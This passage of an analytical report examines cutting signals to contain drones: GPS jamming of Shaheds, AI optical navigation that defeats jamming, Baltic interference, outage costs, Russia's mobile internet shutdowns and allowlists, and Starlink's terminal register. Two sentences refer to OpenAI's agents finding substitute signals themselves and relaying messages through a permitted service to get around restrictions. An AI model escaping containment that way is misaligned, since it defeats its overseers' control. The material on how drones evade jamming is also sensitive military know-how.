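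The error a target allows matters as much as the length of the flight. Satellite-guided rockets fly for a few minutes at most, but they must land within metres of a small target. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports figures that Ukraine's armed forces gave to researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute. The share of American-made GMLRS rockets that hit fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023–2024, and often to about 8% in 2025. Russian air defences also learned to shoot the rockets down, so jamming accounts for only part of the fall.

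Cameras can correct the drift. In the simplest method, software tracks features on the ground from one image to the next and calculates how far the drone has moved. This still accumulates error, though usually much more slowly than accelerometers. A better method compares the view below with stored maps or satellite pictures to get a fresh position, which removes the earlier drift. If a match succeeds once a minute, the cheaper sensor in the table drifts at most about 18 metres between matches, however long the flight. Matching works poorly over open water or fresh snow, in fog, and where the stored pictures are out of date.

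A human pilot can also navigate without satellites by watching the drone's video and recognising the landscape, but this requires a video link. Jammers can attack a radio link, and Schwennesen calls video transmission an acute vulnerability for both sides in Ukraine. Mobile phone networks and satellite internet can also carry the link. Some drones instead trail an optical fibre, which jammers cannot disrupt but which limits their range to the length of the fibre.

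### What jamming did to Russia's long-range drones

Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds as the Geran. The basic version has no pilot and no AI. It follows a programmed route, often for hundreds of kilometres, so by the drift formula it should be easy to jam, and for a time it was. According to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, which appears to date from late 2024, electronic warfare (mainly jamming and spoofing) accounted for 45% of Russian drones over two months.

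Russia responded by improving its drones' antennas. A signal reaches each element of a multi-element antenna at a slightly different moment, so the antenna can determine the signal's direction and cancel whatever arrives from the jammer, while still receiving the satellites overhead. It can cancel only a limited number of directions at once, so the defender needs more jammers in more places. Yurii Ihnat of the Ukrainian air force says in Ukrinform's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with new tech, EW protection* that it now takes more stations to suppress one Shahed.

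The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counted 886 hits from 5,131 Shahed launches that month, or 17.27%, the third-highest monthly rate of the year. In November, 826 of 5,447 hit, about 15%. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, refer to a lower penetration rate of 8–10%. The difference may be partly due to whether analysts count decoys.

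None of these figures shows the effect of jamming alone, since guns, missiles and interceptor drones also bring down many Shaheds and Ukraine's air force adds the categories together. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) describes an attack in December 2025 by 270 explosive Shaheds and 196 decoys. The air force reported "shooting down or suppressing" 417 of them, about 90%, but a million people still lost power in the attack.

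A suppressed drone may still do harm because it has an engine, fuel and a warhead. If it has only lost its way, it will come down somewhere nobody chose. Trench Art reports that Ukrainian spoofing tricks some Shaheds into landing, which is much closer to containment than leaving them to wander.

Jamming also cost Russia money after it became less effective. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found that Russia's attack drones became steadily more expensive as Russia tried to reduce the effect of cheap countermeasures, including electronic warfare. They expect Russia to keep paying more per drone for a better chance of getting through, even if that means fewer drones.

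### How AI guidance changed the result

IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned drone became obsolete within three months because jamming and spoofing had advanced. The team turned to optical navigation using a neural network, a program that learns from examples, so that a drone could continue its mission with every radio and satellite link jammed. The network can learn to recognise the same crossroads in summer and winter, or from a different angle, which gives it an advantage over older map matching.

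Map matching is decades old, and Ukraine now uses it as a backup. According to Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026), Ukrainian special forces expect their medium-range drones to lose contact with operators occasionally, and terrain-matching software takes over when that happens.

Other software handles the final approach. In a typical design, a person picks out a vehicle on the video, and the software keeps it centred in the image and steers towards it. The drone then needs neither a position nor a pilot in the area where the defender's jammers are strongest. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres that home in semi-autonomously in this way, cost only thousands of dollars each, and are much more resistant to jamming. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this class on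 Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026.

Air defences can still shoot down drones that use a camera and AI for guidance. RUSI estimates, as reported by Militarnyi, that only around 10% of Ukrainian strike drones reach their targets after passing through Russian air defences. No published figures compare the same drone with and without AI guidance under the same jamming, so although AI guidance clearly helps, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

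Cutting a signal may not contain an AI system, because AI can remove the need for that signal. Engineers built this substitute into the drones after learning from jamming which input the drones could not do without, whereas OpenAI's agents found theirs on their own. A defender facing such a drone has to block or deceive its camera with smoke, darkness or decoys, or destroy the drone.

### Aircraft, ships and clocks

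Jamming over the Baltic has affected far more aircraft than drones. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* reports that the region's governments told the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization that interference had hit nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. In April it affected an average of 27.4% of the region's flights, and investigators traced the source to Russia. Dnes.bg's *Как руската електронна война принуждава корабите да се откажат от GPS?*, a Bulgarian account of an investigation by *The Times*, cites Swedish figures showing that incidents in Sweden's airspace rose twentyfold from 2023 to 2025, peaking at 248 in June 2025.

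GPS interference continued in 2026. From 21 to 23 November, GPS failed much more noticeably than usual around Stockholm, Gotland, Tallinn and Helsinki. BlackSeaNews' *Естонія, Швеція та Фінляндія зіткнулися зі збоями GPS* links the disturbance to a drone attack on a Russian ship at the time. In *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, Katola (2026) reports disagreement about who was responsible. A Danish naval officer points mostly to Russia, while an analyst traces the Stockholm interference to a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off. Katola also describes a Finnair flight to Kuopio, Finland, that broke off its approach because of interference, then landed on time after switching to another runway and direction.

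Most airliners can cope without satellite navigation because they have other instruments. The UK government estimates that a week without it would cost aviation only £4 million, and notes that landing procedures at Heathrow do not use it. Small airports can be worse off. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, in 2024 after two crews had to abandon their landings.

Ships have fewer alternatives. A senior Lithuanian security official told *The Times* that jamming had affected shipping much more seriously than aviation. Finland's coast guard calls the interference practically constant in the eastern Gulf of Finland and thinks it probably contributed to several near-collisions. The interference corrupts the automatic identification system, through which ships broadcast their positions to one another, so a ship with a working receiver may still see its neighbours in the wrong place. Several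 German warships briefly lost GPS during an exercise in the Gulf of Gdańsk in April 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku. Konsekwencje dla żeglugi*.

Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reports that Jens Nielsen, who owns and captains a cargo ship, had no proper GPS signal for a full day on 29 July between Gdańsk and Gotland in the Baltic. His autopilot stopped working, so somebody had to steer by hand using a magnetic compass. He says this works but is less exact, and that some channels have only electronic markers. A monitoring station on the Danish island of Bornholm had recorded 30 cases of jamming and spoofing in 2026 by August, compared with 16 in all of 2025. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for over a thousand commercial vessels in the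 Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea in one day in March 2026.

Clocks fail more slowly, because many telephone and power installations contain a good clock that can keep time for hours, days or longer after the satellite signal disappears, which engineers call holdover. Holdover protects them well against a short jam but less well against spoofing, because nothing prompts equipment that has accepted a false time to switch to its own clock. *Samfunnsøkonomisk analyse av satellittbaserte PNT-tjenester* (Johnsen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Norwegian government, warns that timing errors can spread from one digital system to another in ways that are hard to detect.

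### What an outage costs

The official American estimate, by O'Connor and colleagues, is that a 30-day satellite navigation outage would cost the US economy about $30 billion, or roughly $1 billion a day, with a range of $16 billion to $35 billion. An outage during the spring planting season could cost $45 billion, because many farmers steer their machinery by satellite. The largest losses outside farming would be in shipping and boating ($10.4 billion) and telecommunications ($9.8 billion). The electricity sector would lose $275 million and finance almost nothing.

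The UK government estimates that losing satellite navigation would cost £1.4 billion over 24 hours and £7.6 billion over seven days. Emergency services, shipping and roads account for nearly 88% of the seven-day loss. Emergency call handlers would struggle to locate callers, automatic port cranes would stop, and traffic would slow even for drivers who never use a navigation device. Train services would also be disrupted, partly because some trains use satellite positions to select which doors to open.

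The two daily figures are similar, but the British economy is much smaller. A billion dollars is less than 1.7% of America's daily output, whereas £1.1 billion was close to a fifth of Britain's in 2019, the year of the British study's data. The two countries are unlikely to differ that much in how heavily they depend on satellite navigation. A large part of the gap comes from method, since the British study included the cost of slower ambulances and congestion, while the American one concentrated on ten industries. O'Connor and colleagues say their total is probably too low.

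The newest official estimate, by Johnsen and colleagues in March 2026, puts losses at about 3.4 billion Norwegian kroner over seven days, excluding defence. More than half of that is in the oil and gas industry. Johnsen and colleagues also argue that the sectors with the largest losses are not the most dangerous to disrupt. Power, finance and telecommunications have small direct losses because they have backups, but the other sectors depend on them.

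Some American estimates are higher, though most come from people with an interest in backups. Adtran's *Counting the cost of GPS vulnerability* reports that the Brattle Group, a consultancy, estimated $58.2 billion for a month. NextNav, which is developing a ground-based alternative to GPS, paid for that study. Parolini's *GNSS The Hidden Load Bearer* estimates $10–20 billion a day by extrapolating from a disaster that hit one sector in Texas, a much looser method than counting losses industry by industry.

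| Estimate | Scenario | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Connor and colleagues | US, 30 days | $30 billion ($45 billion in planting season) | $1 billion |
| Adtran, reporting Brattle | US, one month | $58.2 billion | about $1.9 billion |
| Parolini | US, long outage | not given | $10–20 billion |
| UK government | UK, 7 days | £7.6 billion | £1.1 billion |
| UK government | UK, 24 hours | £1.4 billion | £1.4 billion |
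| Johnsen and colleagues | Norway, 7 days | 3.4 billion kroner | 0.5 billion kroner |

These estimates are for whole countries, and no one would cut off a country's satellite navigation to stop a drone. Under the rule for weighing a cut, if a drone has a 2% chance of doing its harm and jamming would prevent 30% of that harm, a 24-hour outage across Britain would be worth its cost only if the harm exceeded about £237 billion.

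Local jamming or spoofing costs less, though the amount depends heavily on the place. The UK government examined two cases. Jamming around the port of Dover for a day could hold up as much as £334 million of goods and leave over 850 lorries in a queue more than 10 kilometres long. Spoofing on a stretch of motorway near Heathrow would cost about £1.28 million.

Backups would reduce these losses, by almost half in the British seven-day case. But the United States switched off Loran, its older ground-based system, and witnesses at a congressional hearing in June 2026 noted that the country still has no replacement, unlike China and Russia, according to New Kerala's *GPS Attack Could Trigger Economic Catastrophe, US Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Companies will probably not fill the gap. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs that firms gain too little from backup time sources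 to justify the price, because most of the benefit goes to others. An open backup would also help drones, since any signal that guides a ship through a jammed strait can also guide a drone.

### How a defender keeps his own signal

A jammer drowns out the civilian signal for every receiver in range, including those on the defender's own drones and vehicles. The drift formula suggests that small jammers close to the site they protect disrupt the defender's equipment less than one large jammer covering a region, and small jammers also affect fewer airliners. Suppose a defender jams a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres around a power station and flies one of its own drones out from the centre at 50 metres a second. The drone takes 200 seconds to leave the circle, and by then its position estimate has drifted by 200 metres if it uses the cheaper sensor. Once outside, it receives the satellites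 again and corrects the error. An attacking drone loses the signal on the way in and doesn't get it back before reaching the target.

GPS satellites also broadcast encrypted military signals, partly on frequencies away from the centre of the civilian signal, so an army can jam the civilian signal while its own receivers keep working. Encryption makes the military signals very difficult to imitate, but they are still weak when they reach the ground, and a strong enough jammer on the right frequencies can jam them too.

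The United States, which runs GPS, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. It then stopped, relying instead on its ability to deny the signal in particular regions. Space Policy Directive 7, the current American policy, calls for denying hostile forces the use of the system without unduly disrupting civilians outside the area of military operations. Martin (2026), who heads the government office that coordinates satellite navigation policy, puts the directive first in an overview of national policy in *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) Policy Update*.

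### Who may jam

Private jamming is illegal in most countries. In the United States, the Communications Act forbids anyone to interfere wilfully with licensed or government radio signals, which include GPS, and federal law also bans the sale of jammers to the public. The ban on interference applies even to people who own the land or the drone. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, proposed a fine of almost $32,000 for a driver whose jammer disturbed a satellite-based landing aid at Newark airport. He apparently wanted only to stop his employer from tracking his truck. In Britain, deliberate interference can lead to two years in prison.

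Governments exempt themselves to varying degrees. Congress has allowed the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security to disrupt drones that threaten certain sites, and in December 2025 it extended similar powers to trained state and local police. International rules are weaker. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio, prohibits harmful interference with other countries' services but leaves states largely free in how they use military radio equipment. The Baltic governments can complain about the jamming, but no authority can force it to stop.

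Instead of jamming, a company worried about what its own AI-guided drone might do can legally disconnect the drone's satellite antenna or switch off the receiver, without affecting the neighbours' navigation. It has to do this before take-off or over a link that still works. If the drone is already in the air and no longer responds to commands, the company has to call someone authorised to jam, and a short flight may be over before they arrive.

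## Cutting mobile internet and satellite links in the war in Ukraine

A drone that has lost its satellite signal can still receive commands, and sometimes work out a rough position, through the mobile phone network. Since May 2025 Russia has repeatedly switched off mobile internet over much of its territory, officially to keep Ukrainian drones from using it. In February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite internet service, made a much narrower cut by blocking unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine. Like the jammed drones, the drones targeted by these cuts mostly follow preset routes or have pilots, so they are relevant to AI only to the extent that an AI system would depend on the same links.

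### What a phone network gives a drone

According to Soha's Vietnamese report *Lần đầu tiên Nga giải thích tường tận hiện tượng lạ*, Alexei Rogozin, head of an association of Russian aircraft manufacturers, says Ukraine's FP-2 attack drones have carried SIM cards from one company in Israel and another in Hong Kong. The companies connect machines such as trackers and sensors through local phone networks in many countries. With a modem, the drone registers with a Russian network like any other device and can roam between operators. It can then send back its position, technical readings and video, and receive course corrections.

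A drone that carries a radio map of the area can also estimate its position from phone towers, which transmit constantly. Rogozin calls this more complicated, because the drone needs special software and has to combine the result with its other instruments. But the towers keep transmitting when the authorities block only the internet. By his account, such a shutdown interferes with the video, the readings and the commands, but the drone keeps flying on its own.

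How much cutting a drone's link matters depends on the target. An oil refinery doesn't move, so a drone can fly to its coordinates without contacting anyone. A parked bomber may have moved since planners last saw it, but a pilot watching live video can look for it. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine sent more than a hundred small piloted drones against Russian airbases, and analysts counted more than 20 aircraft hit. Alexei Tsydenov, head of the Siberian region of Buryatia, says the drones took off from trucks and their pilots controlled them over mobile networks, according to UA.News' *In Buryatia, mobile internet will be blocked*.

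Spiderweb is also the best argument for cutting the network before any alarm. A drone launched five kilometres from its target and flying at 100 kilometres an hour arrives in three minutes, which leaves hardly any time to notice it and have the phone companies switch off mobile data. An authority that fears this kind of attack would have to keep mobile data off permanently around every likely target.

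### How far the shutdowns have spread

Russia began the shutdowns before Spiderweb, cutting mobile internet in more than 40 regions ahead of the Victory Day celebrations in May 2025. Na Svyazi, a Russian project that collects users' complaints and checks them with technical tools, counted 69 shutdowns that month and 662 in June. Meduza's *Russia saw record 2,099 mobile Internet shutdowns in July, researchers say* (2025) reports that most of the shutdowns affected only part of a city or region. Kohanets's *Russia Recorded Nearly 12,000 Internet Shutdowns Since May 2025, Report Says* gives a total of 11,903 from May to 29 December. In September 2026, Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026) still put the rate at about 2,000 a month.

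These counts depend on what a monitor treats as one shutdown. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports that Amnezia, which provides software for getting around internet blocks, recorded only 80 incidents in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. At Na Svyazi's usual rate, the count for the same five weeks would be well over 2,000.

The number of regions affected has been steadier. Another group, Runet Monitor, found restrictions in 65 regions on 30 October 2025, according to *State control over the internet and digital platforms*, a report by the EU agency EUAA. It found them in 59 regions on 21 September 2026 and in 60 to 70 a day in November 2026. Russia has a little over eighty regions.

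Authorities in parts of the Ulyanovsk region, which has military factories, have said that mobile internet will stay off until the war ends. In November 2026, Tsydenov said the restrictions in Buryatia, about 4,500 kilometres from Ukraine, would also last until the war ends. Buryatia has announced no drone threats since the full-scale invasion began, although one of the bases that Ukraine struck in Operation Spiderweb is in the neighbouring Irkutsk region.

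Central Moscow had no mobile internet from 5 March 2026 until about 24 March. Restrictions in St Petersburg began on 9 March. Moscow's most recent acknowledged restriction was in late October. On 23 November people in both cities reported failures of mobile and home internet, but Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) gives no known cause, so this may have been an ordinary breakdown.

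Russians usually cannot find out which it was. In November 2026 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, acknowledged in a court case that a restricted government resolution from September 2025 governs the shutdowns. UA.News' *The Russian Federal Security Service (FSB) acknowledged the existence of a government* reports that phone companies must not disclose their dealings with the FSB or the measures they take. Twenty-four residents of the Volgograd region had sued over the outages. The district court dismissed their complaint three times before a higher court made it hear the case.

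### The list of sites that stay up

To soften the effect, Russia's digital ministry published an allowlist in September 2025. Its minister, Maksut Shadayev, had promised that it would cover "all resources essential to everyday life" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The list began with the government services portal, large Russian internet companies, state media and the state-backed messaging app MAX. The ministry later added banks, taxi services, food delivery and more online shops. The list had over 500 entries in April 2026 and 900 in November, according to Sobaka.ru's *«Белый список» почти некуда расширять, говорят в Минцифры*.

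Russia's white list of permitted sites may not grow much further. Phone companies enforce it with deep packet inspection, equipment that examines traffic to identify the service it belongs to, and they must do this for every subscriber in the affected area each time a phone contacts a site. According to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026), Shadayev said in November that the list was close to its technical limit. Kolomychenko had expected such a limit in *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (2025). Russia has more than 6 million companies and sole traders, most with their own site or app, so a list of 900 can include only a tiny fraction. Many Russian sites also rely on foreign servers and would fail even if the ministry listed the sites.

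The ministry has chosen entries mainly by daily audience, and the FSB has to approve them. Now that space is short, the ministry also plans to consider how badly people need a service. Shadayev has mentioned medical apps and maps of filling stations. Kommersant's *«Белые» места на исходе* quotes Alexei Smirnov, chairman of a Russian software company, as saying that firms handling electronic freight documents are helpless in a shutdown and don't know how to apply for a place.

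The list works against drones because the pilot's server isn't on it. But it may leave the kind of gap that OpenAI's agents used in 2026, when a permitted service passed their messages on. A pilot could in principle send short commands through an account on a listed messaging app. Live video would be much harder to send that way, and the security services could read the messages, but each service added to the list is another one to check.

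The list also makes the country depend more on a few companies. In October 2026 drones struck the cloud infrastructure of Yandex, whose services are among the most prominent on the list. *У найбільших містах Росії*, a Ukrainian report in Ekonomichna Pravda, says that Yandex recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

### Whether the shutdowns stopped drones

No public measurement shows that the shutdowns reduced Ukrainian strikes. The nearest thing to one covers only the first seven weeks. The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June* compares 200 shutdowns with at least 263 confirmed drone attacks between 1 May and 18 June 2025. Only 78 of the shutdowns coincided with an attack, and 26 regions had shutdowns without any reported drone activity. The Insider also gives the number of successful strikes:

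| Period in 2025 | Shutdowns | Successful drone strikes | Strikes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | not counted | 23 | 0.74 |
| April | not counted | 11 | 0.37 |
| May | 39 | 21 | 0.68 |
| 1–18 June | 161 | at least 15 | 0.83 |

Strikes did not become rarer as shutdowns multiplied. But the June figure comes from military reports and the others from a Ukrainian open-source project, so they may not be comparable. The table also leaves out how many drones Ukraine launched. If it launched twice as many in June as in April, hits could have risen even if the shutdowns stopped a good share of the drones. The poor match between shutdowns and attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as Russian Election Monitor points out, officials may be ordering shutdowns ahead of attacks they fear. The Russian military could settle much of this by publishing its radar records and details of the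 wreckage it holds.

Without such figures, people argue from how drones work. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov has called the shutdowns "absolutely justified and necessary", according to Associated Press' *Frustrations grow in Russia over cellphone internet outages that disrupt daily life*. Sergei Tovkach, who runs a Russian drone company, told The Insider in 2025 that Ukrainian drones had "stopped hitting their targets" and had no other means of guidance. But strike counts from those weeks show that the drones were still hitting targets, and Ukrainian drones also carry satellite receivers, inertial sensors and map-matching cameras.

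Bob Tollast, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, calls the shutdowns "quite a desperate tactic" in RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026). He says many Ukrainian drones have several navigation methods, and keeping them off a civilian phone network means blacking out large areas. He warned that drones that lose their link may go off course and hit civilians, according to UNIAN's *Регулярні відключення мобільного інтернету готують росіян до цифрової ізоляції*, a Ukrainian summary of an NBC News report.

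Some supporters of the war also doubt that the shutdowns work. UNIAN's summary quotes a pro-war Russian correspondent who saw no evidence that the shutdowns affected the strikes and thought the shutdowns were turning into a mockery of ordinary Russians. Another wrote that Ukraine had immediately understood the countermeasure and switched to satellite links, which he believed Russia could not jam. Neither had data, but as supporters of the war they had no reason to play down a defence that worked.

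Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian digital rights lawyer, says in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026) that the shutdowns certainly reduce attacks "to some extent", but that the number of attacks has risen since they began. The shutdowns probably hamper drones that a pilot steers over the mobile network but do little against drones that fly to fixed coordinates. There is no public figure for how many Ukrainian drones are steered over the mobile network.

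### The charge of censorship

Many critics think Russia is using drones as an excuse for its internet shutdowns. *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, argues that security is largely a pretext for isolating Russians from independent information, and that the shutdowns are a way to test a national system of approved sites. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) says the Moscow shutdown was probably about more than security, and notes that it coincided with new legal powers for the state to run the internet centrally.

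The strongest evidence for the charge is that the government also slowed fibre-optic broadband in cities such as St Petersburg, according to OSW, although long-range drones do not use home broadband. The authorities have also moved to block Telegram, Russia's most popular messaging app, while promoting MAX, which critics believe the security services monitor. Officials also defend some of these restrictions by saying that foreign agents recruit saboteurs through social networks. That may be true, but the same argument would justify restricting nearly any means of communication.

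Mark Galeotti, a historian of Russia, accepts that many of the drones sent against Russian cities use mobile signals, and finds the official explanation for the shutdowns plausible if they work, according to Verkkouutiset's *Professori paljastaa kaoottisen totuuden Venäjän nettikatkoksista*. Most home connections have stayed up, which suggests that the shutdowns are not mainly meant to keep Russians from reading foreign news. Access Now, a digital rights group, suggests that local officials order some of the shutdowns to show loyalty.

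The same filter can serve both of the government's aims. It blocks every foreign newspaper as well as a drone pilot's server, so officials who introduced it against drones would have a reason to keep it after the attacks stopped.

### What Russians lost

Estimates of the cost of the Moscow shutdown start at about 1 billion roubles ($12.6 million) a day. Volokita (2026), in *US$12.6 million gone every day*, traces this figure to IT industry sources who spoke to the newspaper Kommersant. They estimated losses of 3 to 5 billion roubles over the first five days, based on the digital economy's share of regional output. The Internet Protection Society, a Russian campaign group, calculated that mobile outages cost 4.8 billion roubles a day at their peak, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The society estimated later losses at about 1 billion roubles a day because the outages had become intermittent.

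Both figures are calculated from output, not from records of lost sales. They overstate the loss when customers buy the same thing the next day, and understate it when a firm has to buy new equipment or closes. OSW thinks the true cost may be several times the lower estimate.

At 1 billion roubles a day, the nineteen-day shutdown in Moscow cost about $240 million, or $12.6 million a day. Under the rule for weighing a cut, it was worthwhile only if it prevented at least that much expected damage each day. If it prevented a tenth of the drone damage, which is an invented figure, the expected damage without the shutdown would have to be at least $126 million a day.

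National estimates are further apart. Top10VPN, a research group, put the cost of 37,166 hours of disruption in 2025 at $11.9 billion, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The total exceeds the 8,760 hours in a year because Top10VPN counts overlapping outages separately, and it includes blocks on social media as well as loss of connection, according to the group's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. The Internet Protection Society's minimum estimate for August 2025, one of the worst months, was 26.5 billion roubles, or roughly $330 million, according to The New Times' *In Russia, a new record for internet shutdowns was set in August* (2025). Eight such months would come to $2.6 billion, less than a quarter of Top10VPN's total.

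Much of the harm is lost time. During the Moscow shutdown, people could not order taxis through an app, load maps or use some cash machines, and shops could not take cards unless their terminals had a wired connection. The Bell's *Moscow’s not calling* reports that couriers, taxis, car-sharing companies and shops suffered most, and that emergency medical staff had trouble sending information. Parents of children with diabetes told Russian media that their blood-sugar monitoring apps stopped working. Russians also seem to be giving up on mobile data. CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026) reports that mobile traffic fell in the first half of 2026, by 40% in some regions.

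Russian officials have complained that the shutdowns and the blocking of messaging apps cut off the channels regional administrations use to communicate with each other and monitor public sentiment (Pertsev, 2025). State organisations have gone back to landlines. They and other state-linked buyers spent 118 million roubles (€1.26 million) on landline phones in the first eight months of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Peskov has said that the president's staff use landlines during outages, and the head of the state telecoms company Rostelecom has urged Russians to keep one at home "like a fire extinguisher", according to Euronews' *Russia's internet shutdowns push state firms back to landline phones* (2026). The sum is tiny for a country of Russia's size, however, and UA.News' *Russian state companies more than triple spending on landline phones* gives other reasons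 for the increase, including a switch to Russian-made telephone systems.

The most serious loss is air-raid warnings, which travel over the same network that the authorities cut to protect people from air raids. Antoniuk describes a 2025 attack on a factory in Izhevsk that killed three people and injured 35. No siren sounded, and residents who had lost mobile internet could not see the warnings on Telegram. Na Svyazi said the restrictions had not knocked the drones off course and that those killed could have survived with a timely warning. In Cheboksary in September 2026, some subscribers received no alerts and others received dozens of identical ones.

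The shutdowns are only partly to blame for missed attack warnings. Sirens need no internet, but Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated that at least 36 civilians died in the summer of 2026 in strikes during which the authorities had not switched them on. Text messages don't need mobile data either, but people in seven regions told the outlet that they almost never received one about an attack. The emergency ministry's app is on the allowlist, though Darbinyan says its notifications may still fail because they pass through Google's servers, which aren't. The digital ministry is now planning a wired radio network for warnings.

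### Blocking only suspect devices

Russia has also tried to cut off drones without cutting off everyone. A foreign SIM card now gets no mobile data for 24 hours after it first connects to a Russian network, and since late 2025 the same has applied to Russian SIM cards that have been abroad. A drone that crossed the border with a working SIM card would lose its connection for the rest of its flight, because it would reach its target long before the 24 hours ended. Russian travellers can restore service by solving a puzzle meant to be hard for machines or by calling their phone company. Jacobs's *Russia is cutting mobile data for travelers for up to 24 hours* describes people in border areas losing service because their phones had picked up a foreign tower.

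This would not have stopped an attack like Spiderweb if the drones carried SIM cards that had been active inside Russia for more than a day. Under a second measure, from April 2027 networks will refuse ordinary service to any phone or modem whose identification number, the IMEI, is missing from a state register. According to UA.News' Polish report *W Rosji zaczną odłączać niezarejestrowane smartfony od sieci komórkowej*, devices with foreign SIM cards will have 30 days to comply, which is ample time for a drone that has already got through its first 24 hours. A drone builder might also copy the number of a registered phone.

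Both measures disrupt bystanders far less than a shutdown does. If they worked well, the government would have little reason to keep cutting off whole regions to stop drones. It has continued the shutdowns for about a year since the SIM-card rule took effect, which suggests either that drones still get past the rule or that the shutdowns have another purpose.

### Starlink's register of approved terminals

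Ukraine had a harder version of the same problem because both armies were using Starlink. SpaceX cannot legally sell Starlink to Russia, but Russian units had smuggled in thousands of terminals through third countries. They used the terminals to direct troops and mounted some on attack drones, which could then receive commands where Ukraine was jamming GPS and radio. SpaceX could not simply switch off service in the occupied territory, since Ukrainian forces needed it there too.

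SpaceX and the Ukrainian government therefore sorted the terminals by owner. Ukrainian civilians registered theirs through public service centres and soldiers through their commanders, and SpaceX blocked the rest. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said on 5 February 2026 that the Russian terminals no longer worked. *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026) cites a source on Ukraine's general staff who said this was true along the whole front. Russian military bloggers confirmed that terminals were failing in large numbers, so the cut worked.

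Its effect on the fighting was smaller than the first announcements suggested. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, said that control of Russian troops had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. Accounts from the front in The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* were more mixed. A deputy battalion commander said that assaults had slowed but not stopped, the chief of staff of the Azov Corps had not yet noticed any effect, and a drone operator expected the cut to "buy us a few weeks".

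The Russians looked for substitutes at once. Thubron, in *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff*, lists optical fibre, radio bridges and digital modems, none of them as fast or convenient. Russian forces also advertised for people inside Ukraine who would register terminals in their own names. An allowlist can't detect this, because the terminals appear properly registered.

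Some of the substitutes were dangerous. WSFL-TV's *Elon Musk flipped a switch* describes Ukrainian drones attacking Russian technicians as they climbed towers to install relay stations. It also reports that ground vehicles driven remotely over Starlink, which had carried ammunition and supplies to the front, stopped working, and that soldiers made the deliveries instead and died in greater numbers. The vehicles seem to have had a safe fallback in the narrow sense that they stopped, but the supplies still had to be delivered.

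Ukrainian units lost service too. Tetiana Chornovol, a combat officer, wrote that two of her positions had lost communication and that her unit had brought in another system. Beskrestnov said the problems affected soldiers who had not sent in lists of their privately owned terminals in time. A drone pilot whose unit had registered right away reported no trouble. At first SpaceX updated its list only once a day, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*, so even a unit that had submitted its paperwork might have had to wait. Nobody has published the number of Ukrainian terminals that lost service.

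The Starlink cut worked better than Russia's mobile internet shutdowns, partly because Russian troops had nothing comparable to switch to, whereas Ukrainian long-range drones can often keep flying without the phone network. The register also meant that most of the loss fell on Russian troops, while Ukrainians who registered in time kept their service. Separating the two sides' users was easier with Starlink because one company runs it and Ukraine could tell that company which terminals were its own.

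### Depending on one supplier

Whoever can cut off one army's Starlink terminals can also cut off the other's. By late 2025 Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, which its armed forces used to pass on intelligence, watch live drone video and direct artillery. For drones that fly deep into occupied territory, Ukraine relies on Starshield, a more secure military version that SpaceX provides mainly under contracts with the Pentagon.

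On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian pilots found that their drones lost the Starlink connection above about 160 kilometres an hour. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that recorded hits on Russian equipment that day were 71% below the previous month's average, according to an open-source monitoring project. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night, because slower drones are easier to shoot down. Weather or the number of drones flown could explain part of a single day's drop, but it is much larger than any change visible in the figures for Russia's shutdowns, and it came from limiting a link that the drones could not do without.

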